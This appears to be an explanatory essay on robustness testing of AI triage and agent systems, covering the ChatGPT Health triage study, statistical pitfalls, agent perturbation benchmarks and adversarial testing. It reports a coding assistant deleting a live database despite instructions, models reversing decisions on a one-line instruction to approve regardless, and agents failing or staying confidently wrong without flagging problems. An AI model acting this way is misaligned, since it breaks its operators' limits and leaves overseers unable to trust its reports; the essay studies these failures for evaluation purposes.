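On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began a factorial test of it, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The service only gives advice, but the same test would work on an agent that books appointments or sends ambulances.

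They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes ran in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. That made 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

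- A: no appointment needed, keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: a routine appointment in the coming weeks
- C: medical attention within 24 to 48 hours
- D: emergency care immediately

Three physicians who co-authored the study had independently used clinical guidelines to assign the correct level to each vignette, and they agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had one correct level. The other half were "edge" cases, for which either of two adjacent levels was acceptable.

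Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies, and they covered two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did (undertriage) in 33 of the 64 responses to these vignettes (51.6%), and 28 of the 33 were for the asthma scenario. Its explanations mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

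An error like this could kill someone, but the rate of 51.6% depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Without the asthma scenario, the rate would have been 5 in 32, or about 16%. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no undertriage in 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the rate was 17%. Sixteen variants of one asthma attack are much weaker evidence than sixteen different emergencies would be.

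Adding laboratory results and other findings to each scenario seemed to help more in less urgent cases than in emergencies. Accuracy on the clear vignettes rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, and nearly all of the gain came from less urgent cases, where normal results stopped the model from sending people to a doctor needlessly. In emergencies, the number of correct answers fell from 17 to 14 out of 32, a difference that could easily be chance.

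The result was much clearer for a pair of vignettes in which a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a suicide helpline in all 16 conditions when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results have no bearing on whether a suicidal person needs a helpline. In another scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts after failed antidepressant treatment, and the banner appeared in all 16 conditions with the laboratory results but in only 7 of 16 without them, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Because the effects ran in opposite directions, averaging the two scenarios would hide much of the problem.

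### Why the odds ratio is 11.7 and not 4.5

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested eight prespecified hypotheses, none about interactions between factors. Only the comments by friends or relatives had a statistically significant effect, and only in edge cases. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and 32 of 240 with one. The comments included both false alarms and false reassurance, and 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

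The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. With a comment, the odds of a shift were 32 to 208, and without one they were 8 to 232. The ratio of the two is:

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

Yet the study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The 4.5 figure compares all responses that had a comment with all those that did not, while 11.7 estimates how much a comment multiplies the odds within a single case, using a regression that gives each case its own baseline tendency to shift.

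The two figures differ even when a comment multiplies the odds of a shift by the same factor in every case. In one invented case, a comment raises the probability of a shift from 10% to 50%, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 1. In another, it raises the probability from 50% to 90%, so the odds rise from 1 to 9. The odds ratio is 9 in both cases, but the average probability rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only about 5.4. This gap widens as the cases' baselines differ more.

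With a comment, the probability of a shift rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, making a shift four times as likely, not 11.7 times. The increase of ten percentage points is the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how many patients would get different advice.

### "No significant effect" and invariance

Among the clear vignettes that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 white patients, a difference of 2.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant. In a clinician's commentary, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that the model did not show the biases that others had found in such advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues write at one point of "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

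Their data don't support that conclusion, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The confidence interval runs from about −8 to +14 points, so the results are compatible with no difference, but also with ChatGPT Health undertriaging Black patients 14 points more often. A test with few cases will usually find no significant effect even if a large one exists, so a developer who wanted that result could get it by testing fewer cases.

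In the version of the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the model undertriaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. Even if race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The edit was also imperfect because the prompt stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared mentioning that a patient is Black with not mentioning race at all.

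To support a claim of invariance, a tester can use an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from L to U, the tester may claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin:

−δ < L and U < δ

Here a small or noisy experiment works against the claim, because its interval will be too wide.

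Chun and Elkins used a margin of 3 percentage points in their experiment on emotional stories, citing the tolerances that lenders, emergency departments and universities accept. Eight language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, decided nine cases in lending, medical triage and grade appeals. Compared with neutral passages, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4. In a later extension to five immigration cases, the change was +0.8 points.

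These results and the race comparison cover all four combinations of significance and equivalence. The 3-point margin for the ChatGPT Health comparison is only an illustration, because Ramaswamy and colleagues did not set a margin.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stories, nine original cases, eight models (Chun and Elkins) | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 | no | yes |
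| Emotional stories, immigration cases, eight models (Chun and Elkins) | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 | yes | yes |
| Race, ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | +2.7 | about −8 to +14 | no | no |
| Emotional stories, immigration cases, Llama-3-8B alone (Chun and Elkins) | +6.1 | +3.2 to +8.7 | yes | no |

If the true difference between Black and white patients were zero, the interval would have to shrink from about 11 points on either side to less than 3. That would take about 190 vignettes, roughly 13 times the 14 used in this comparison.

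The last row of the table shows a risk in pooling results across models. An immigration office would probably use one model, and if that model were Llama-3-8B, the reassuring average over eight models would be irrelevant.

Chun and Elkins also made the task harder by removing the rules that declared personal stories inadmissible and placing the story among the facts of the case. The approval rate then rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They describe this result as within the 3-point margin. The estimate is, but the interval extends well beyond it, so equivalence remains unproven by the standard they applied to the main result.

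Flips that cancelled out hardly mattered in the main experiment, because only 2.9% of matched pairs flipped. But in a smaller trial with more manipulative stories, the approval rate rose by only 0.6 points while the reported flip rate was 43%. If that figure is right, it is hard to call the models robust, but it may result from an error in the pairing. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision, so pairing responses to different cases at random would produce a flip rate of about 44% even if the models decided every case correctly.

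On balance, the experiment is good evidence that emotional stories have little effect on these models' average decision when explicit rules determine the answer. It does not show that other kinds of change also have little effect. Seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when the prompt contained a one-line instruction to approve the application regardless.

### The dispute over the forced choice

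All the results for ChatGPT Health come from one style of prompt, which told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose exactly one of the four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Real patients don't write like this. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the failure rate this format caused, and its answer changed between versions.

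The first version, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, appeared in March 2026 and blamed the format "not model capability". They gave five models 17 scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. When the messages resembled those of real patients and the models could answer freely, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 63.6% under the restrictive prompt. On an asthma case, the contrast was dramatic:

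| Model | Emergency care recommended, forced letter | Emergency care recommended, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This was itself a matched perturbation test that varied the output format. It showed that the format could reverse a decision on one case, but not that the format explained the original failure rate, because most of the scenarios were new and none of the models was ChatGPT Health.

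For the October 2026 revision, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the overall result reversed. Accuracy was 81.8% with the exact original prompt, 78.7% when patients wrote naturally and the models answered in free text, and 84.4% when patients wrote naturally but the models had to answer with a letter. On the four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% with natural messages and free-text answers, and 21% with natural messages and letter answers. The researchers changed "not" to "not only" in the title and no longer attribute the failures to format rather than capability.

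Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage told the patient to get care the same day. That is faster than level C, "within 24 to 48 hours", but it isn't level D, so the judges scored it as C. These scores therefore don't show that free text makes the models less safe. In 60% of these answers, the model also told the patient to go to the emergency department if something they could check, such as a glucose reading, turned out badly. A physician reviewed a sample of 23 responses and rated the advice in 20 as safe.

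The 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 51.6%, because the new experiment used only the reference version of each vignette, which included no comments from friends or trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the four emergencies in that version.

The physician reviewed the responses on which the automated judges had disagreed. In fewer than half of them, the level the physician thought right fell within the original study's accepted range. This was one doctor's opinion on a small sample of difficult cases, but it suggests that some of the measured error is disagreement among clinicians, even though the three who set the original answers agreed with one another.

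Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their paper, they acknowledge that a forced letter cannot capture hedged advice, but they argue that the test is lenient because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Ranji, supports this. Language models gave accurate advice on their own, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, an announcement by Mount Sinai, the hospital where most of the team works, mentions plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

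In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect by examining the internal activity of three small open models. On natural messages, free text improved the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points but reduced that of the other two by 10 and 7, though the 7-point drop could be chance. A simple classifier could tell from each model's internal activity, while it was processing the case, whether the patient needed emergency care, and did so about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model had to choose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, although it does not rule out earlier differences.

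### Construct validity

The dispute is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured which letter ChatGPT Health chose after one tidy message. Many readers took the result as the chance that the service would fail a person in an emergency. That reading holds only if the letter matches the advice a patient would receive, the service would give that advice after one message, and the physicians' answers are right. The critics cast doubt on all three assumptions but did not measure the real failure rate.

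More messages would probably change many answers. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of medical advice for patients, notes that a single snapshot cannot show whether a system revises its recommendation properly as the patient reveals more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted answers. This would keep the cases comparable while making the test more like a real consultation.

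Asking a model for its confidence does not solve the problem either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots used the same four levels and rated their confidence in each answer. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including those for all 23 emergencies they undertriaged.

A comparison within a test can be sound even if the test's construct validity is doubtful. The format was the same with and without a friend's comment, so it can't by itself explain why the comments shifted ChatGPT Health's recommendations. Comments may not have the same effect on free-text advice or on another model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 original variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without laboratory results through two other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight variants without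 a comment but in only one of the eight with a comment. So a comment can also change the decision in a clear emergency, which the ChatGPT Health results alone would not have suggested.

The invented benefits office could make a similar mistake. Suppose it measures flip rates by asking the agent to pick "continue", "ask" or "suspend" from a list, while the live agent reads the file, queries the payroll database and then calls a payment tool. Because the flip rates were measured on the list task, the office would need to test at least some pairs through the live interface before relying on those rates.

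### Typos, tone and rewording

Experiments on the wording of medical messages have had results that seem to conflict. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages by adding typos and extra spaces, using uncertain or dramatic language, and changing or removing gender markers. The four models they tested, all from the GPT-4 generation, became about 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home, and made more errors for women. These models are several generations old, so the figures are a baseline for repeating the experiment, not an estimate for current systems.

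Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found more stability. They changed up to half of the characters or words in a text by adding typos, replacing words with others that sound alike, or deleting words. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. But the tasks were classifying texts and answering questions about medical notes, not deciding what a patient should do. They also compared average scores, so individual flips could cancel out. Deleting words reduced performance the most, but this is not clearly a failure of robustness, because a deletion can remove the fact on which the answer depends.

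Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested decisions more directly. Three open models, small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, assessed six invented patients whose condition worsened in three stages. Harada kept the clinical facts the same and varied the instructions in 20 ways, such as politeness, urgency and brevity. By the last stage, the model's preferred action differed from its choice under neutral instructions in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. Recommended actions changed more than diagnoses in all three models. For agents, a test that checked only whether the model understood the case would miss much of the instability in what it did next.

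These rates probably overstate the response to irrelevant details. Some variants specified how much risk to tolerate, and a doctor might reasonably act differently after such an instruction. Harada also did not test whether the actions were correct, so a switch could have been from a bad action to a good one or between two acceptable ones. One model, Gemma 3, often contradicted itself within a single answer. At the last stage, it gave the highest probability to the action it named as its first choice only about 39% of the time.

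### Simulated military crises

A military crisis may have no agreed right answer, so a tester cannot carry out the second step of the matched test and can measure consistency but not accuracy. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written advice in a simulated crisis and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. When they repeated the same prompt, each model gave recommendations that differed in substance, even with the countries anonymized. They also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, with the models' random variation set to the minimum. For most models, rewording could produce more inconsistency than random variation did.

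Free-text answers don't force a complicated plan into a single multiple-choice letter, but they are harder to compare exactly. Two answers can describe the same blockade in different words, or use nearly identical words for plans that differ only in whether to fire first. A measure of similarity in meaning may give that last difference much less weight than a commander would. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment shows that the problem existed and provides a way to measure it, but current models would need a new test.

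## Disturbing an agent during a task of many steps

In the tests described so far, a model received one message or file and produced one answer. An agent takes many steps, and each action affects what it sees next. Suppose the invented benefits agent mistypes a claimant's reference number when it queries the payroll database and gets back another person's wages. Even if it then compares those wages with the income limit correctly, writes a clear letter and follows the rules when it suspends the payment, the claimant still loses the rent money.

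Some actions are also hard to undo. A tester can discard a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent connected to the real payment system would have stopped a real payment. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite being instructed not to. Testers therefore need a copy of the agent's environment that they can reset before every run.

Matched pairs also become harder to interpret. The two runs start identical except for the perturbation, but once the agent acts differently in one of them, it sees different information from then on. The tester can compare how the two runs ended, but can't treat every later difference as a separate effect of the perturbation.

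### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the task is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

It is unrealistic to assume that errors at different steps are independent, and the completion rate depends heavily on this assumption. An error rate of 5% per step over 20 steps means one error per task on average. The agent would complete no tasks if each contained exactly one error, but it would complete 95% of them if all the errors fell on the other 5%, in which it got every step wrong. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because an agent that misreads an unusual payslip at one step is likely to misread it again at the next.

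Agents can also recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs four-fifths of them, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes about 82% of the tasks. An error it doesn't notice may lead to others. These don't reduce the 36%, because the task has already failed, but they can make the failure worse. For example, using the wrong person's wages could lead to a suspension, then a demand for repayment, and then a referral for fraud. Rabanser and colleagues list the rate at which errors accumulate over long tasks as an open research question.

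### Twelve kinds of disturbance

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, disturbed four sources of information that an agent relies on: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. They disturbed each source in three ways, by removing information the agent needed, adding irrelevant information, or introducing an error. For the invented benefits agent, the twelve combinations might look like this:

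| | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | does not say which benefit to check | includes a long story about another case | misspells the claimant's surname |
| Procedures | omit the identity check | include the rules for another benefit | give a database field the wrong name |
| Carried-over context | omits the claimant's change of job | includes a chat about office parking | names the wrong folder for the payslips |
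| Tool descriptions | leave out the payroll query | list a payroll tool that does not exist | say that wages are weekly when they are monthly |

A language model wrote the alterations, and a second model checked that each changed only one source, kept the correct answer the same, and left at least one way to reach it. If the agent needed missing information, it could ask a simulated user.

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and are graded with partial credit. Toolathlon tasks are long, require several software applications, and are graded pass or fail. On each benchmark, every model attempted the 25 original ("clean") tasks and 300 disturbed versions of them. The loss is the drop in score as a percentage of the clean score.

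| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, disturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, disturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
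| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks when disturbed. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents without disturbance, but with it one lost 15.5% and the other 43.1%.

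General capability did not reliably predict how much a model lost either. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models this could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a widely used capability index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. A model's rank on one benchmark was also almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

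The most harmful disturbances also differed between the benchmarks, at least among the five models for which Xu and colleagues had detailed results on both. On APEX-Agents, disturbed procedures and redundant information did the most damage, but several combinations were nearly as bad. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other disturbance.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the source of the disturbed information matters more than the type of disturbance, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured how much pairs of disturbances tended to harm the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs with the same source, 0.37 for pairs of the same type, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither.

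Success rates also don't measure the extra work a disturbance can cause. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on a disturbed task, it processed 73% more text on average than on an undisturbed one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. In a benefits office, the cases that take this long might miss the next round of payments.

### What 25 tasks can show

Each Toolathlon task is worth four points, so Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12.0 means that it solved three tasks. If it had solved two, its loss would have been about 11% instead of 41%. The 300 disturbed versions don't remove this problem, because they are twelve variants of each of the same 25 tasks. Xu and colleagues used the tasks that finished all the runs within their computing budget, so the 25 are not a random sample of Toolathlon's tasks.

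Each model also attempted each clean task only once. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest loss, while Kimi K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. Lucky and unlucky clean runs would produce this pattern even if the disturbances affected every model equally. Luck could explain much of the smaller differences, but hardly a fall from 88.0 to 47.0. The average losses are more reliable than any one model's figure because luck should roughly cancel out over ten models.

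### Whether agents notice a problem

Redundant information tests invariance, because the agent should reach the same result with or without it. Most of the errors in the experiment also test invariance, because Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote the disturbances to make recoverable slips in spelling, naming or settings, and not to change the value of any number or date. Their definition of an incorrect disturbance is broader, and covers any that replaces valid information with false, inconsistent or incompatible content.

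Missing information tests whether the agent notices the gap and then searches or asks for the information. A misleading tool description tests whether the agent notices that the tool does not behave as described.

None of the disturbances tests whether the final answer changes when a relevant fact changes, because the checking model rejected any alteration that made a different answer correct. The benefits office would need separate tests for that. It would also have to count unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asked for documents would do well on tests with missing information.

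Xu and colleagues read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two, the output included a passing expression of doubt, and in one the model identified a problem, decided that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. The output in all 30 runs lacked any suggestion that the instructions, context or tools were faulty. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in the rest of the work.

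One task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its operating earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times the target company's earnings of $466 million. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, although it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, then reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition and not the value it adds.

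Chance probably explains few of the 20 Toolathlon failures among the 30. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved seven clean tasks, and in the 84 disturbed runs of those tasks it failed 20 times and succeeded 64 times. It had almost exactly the same number of successes across all 300 disturbed runs, so it hardly ever solved a disturbed task after failing the clean version. If its results varied much by chance, it should have done so more often.

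However, the audit can't show how often agents notice problems in general. It covers only failed runs from one model, which Xu and colleagues chose because of its large loss. Any run in which the model noticed a gap, asked about it and then succeeded was not among the 30. The audit does show that a failed run may contain no warning for a supervisor to act on.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

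Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to measure how much an agent's results vary when nothing changes. They tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as combining information from websites and files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

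Consistency includes whether the agent reaches the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. If it succeeds in a share p of the runs of one task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. These scores are then averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40 has the same 60% accuracy as one that succeeds in three of five runs on every task, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.04. Five runs are few for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success in each run would score 0.2 on average, not 0, because chance makes the split between successes and failures uneven.

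A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, whereas pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent completes a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while pass@5 is above 99.9%. A programmer who can try five solutions and keep the one that works may care mainly about pass@5, but the benefits office can't choose among results in this way. If its monthly check is right 99% of the time and the months are independent, a claimant has only about an 89% chance of going a year without a wrong decision.

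Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio of accuracies, which they cap at 1:

R = min(accuracy under perturbation / clean accuracy, 1)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, R is 0.90. Without the cap, R equals one minus the relative loss that Xu and colleagues report, so a loss of 21.8% corresponds to an R of about 0.78. Because R compares averages, it can miss flips from right to wrong that are offset by flips from wrong to right.

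Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, which Rabanser and colleagues converted to a number c between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, their version of the Brier score is:

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose the benefits agent is 90% confident in each of two suspensions, one right and one wrong. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, so P is 0.59. If it had reported 50% both times, P would have been 0.75. The score therefore penalises an agent for being overconfident.

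Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues minimized the randomness of word choice wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which matters to anyone auditing their work. Newer models gave better estimates of their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, which a caseworker needs to know when deciding which files to check. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved more slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

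### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately. To score it, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a stated rule by the average severity of the consequences when it does, then subtract the result from one.

Suppose the benefits agent scores 0.95 on each of the other three properties and commits a violation of the maximum severity, 1, in 1% of cases. Its safety score is then 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the overall score from 0.95 to 0.96, despite these catastrophic violations. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

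Their separation is sensible, but it solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of cases also scores 0.99. An office would need to see the number of severe violations as well as the score. On τ-bench, recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which is a concern for an agent that handles payments. GPT-4o, a language model, judged the violations, so these counts may contain errors.

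### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool faults and changes in data format almost perfectly, with ratios close to 1. Xu and colleagues tested mostly newer models, yet those models' average losses correspond to ratios of only 0.78 and 0.74. The two teams disturbed the agents in different ways, which explains most of the conflict.

About 90% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit refusals or lost connections, which are obvious to the agent. The faults initially affected 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in about 10% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent, which could often solve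 the problem by calling again. Only about one call in 500 returned truncated, malformed or empty data.

Their changes to the environment were also mild. They renamed fields and reformatted dates and times but kept all the facts. They acknowledge that these tests cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

Xu and colleagues removed facts or made them misleading, usually without any error message. Their results for Hunyuan-3-High suggest that the lack of a warning matters. The model had a net four fewer successes in 19 cases when they rewrote a tool's description, and one fewer in 19 when they removed a tool, a change the agent can hardly overlook. These numbers are too small to prove much.

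Missing warnings can't be the whole explanation, because redundant information was the most harmful type of disturbance on APEX-Agents, even though it doesn't directly hide anything. The amount of added text may matter, since many of these disturbances added at least 300 irrelevant words.

The tasks also contributed. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused pronounced drops for several on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench limits the damage from a misunderstanding because it allows only a narrow range of valid actions, whereas on GAIA the agent may start an entirely different search. The APEX-Agents and Toolathlon tasks are also long and varied, so a mistake can affect more of the steps that follow.

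Other benchmarks include both obvious and hidden faults. According to Xu and colleagues, ReliabilityBench combines reworded requests with timeouts, partial responses, out-of-date data and changes in data structure, and AgentNoiseBench adds noise to users' instructions and to the results that tools return. The benefits office should similarly test what its agent does when the payroll database is down and when the database returns last year's wages without warning. The second fault is more dangerous because the agent gets no signal to stop. None of these disturbances is a deliberate attack, so good results don't show that the agent would resist one.

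### Training agents under noise

Developers can also expose agents to disturbances during training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning. In some practice runs, the simulated user was vague, inconsistent or long-winded, or the tools returned errors, incomplete results or misleading information. They added noise to at most half of the runs, and increased it only when the model did nearly as well with it as without it.

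The larger model's success rates on retail customer-service tasks, with the noisy versions taken from AgentNoiseBench, were as follows:

| Qwen3-32B | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.1% | 31.1% | 37% |
| Trained without noise | 58.6% | 37.7% | 36% |
| Trained with noise | 60.3% | 43.2% | 28% |

Training without noise improved scores on both clean and noisy tasks but barely changed the relative loss caused by noise. Training with noise reduced that loss without harming performance on clean tasks. The results depended on how much of the training was noisy. On noisy delivery tasks, the smaller model succeeded 21.5% of the time after training on a mix of clean and noisy runs, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.3% when every practice run was noisy.

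The gain is limited, since the larger model still lost more than a quarter of its clean performance. The test noise also resembled the training noise, and several of the same researchers had built AgentNoiseBench. The results therefore don't show how the models would cope with disturbances the researchers hadn't anticipated.

A disturbance can also affect the model itself, such as when an operator compresses it to save money. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, trained a very small model to shop on a simulated website. After ordinary training it completed 57% of the tasks, but this fell to about 2% when they removed a fifth of the channels in one type of layer. Adding controlled noise inside the model during training raised these figures to 60% and 12%. Milder compression, which stored the model's numbers less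 precisely, reduced success from 57% to 45% after ordinary training and from 60% to 56% after training with noise. Larger models may tolerate compression better, but an office that tested the full version of its agent would need to repeat the tests if it then installed a compressed one.

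## Adversarial testing: searching for the worst case

Xu and Rabanser's teams introduced faults that resembled accidents, such as a missing detail or a lost connection, rather than faults chosen to do as much damage as possible. Adversarial testing means searching for the inputs or conditions that make an agent fail. It is needed wherever someone else might search for them for their own gain.

### The worst case and the average

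Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the worst case for image classifiers. They begin with the set of changes that an attacker may make. For an agent's decision d on a file x, let T be the set of allowed changes that leave the right decision y as it was, and let L be the loss from a wrong decision. The two quantities to compare are then:

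average loss = E[ L(d(t(x)), y) ], where t is a typical change drawn at random

worst-case loss = E[ max L(d(t(x)), y) ], where the maximum is over every t in T

E averages over files in both lines, and also over the random changes in the first. In the second, the attacker picks the most damaging change for each file. If L is 1 when the change flips the decision and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss is the worst-case flip rate defined earlier.

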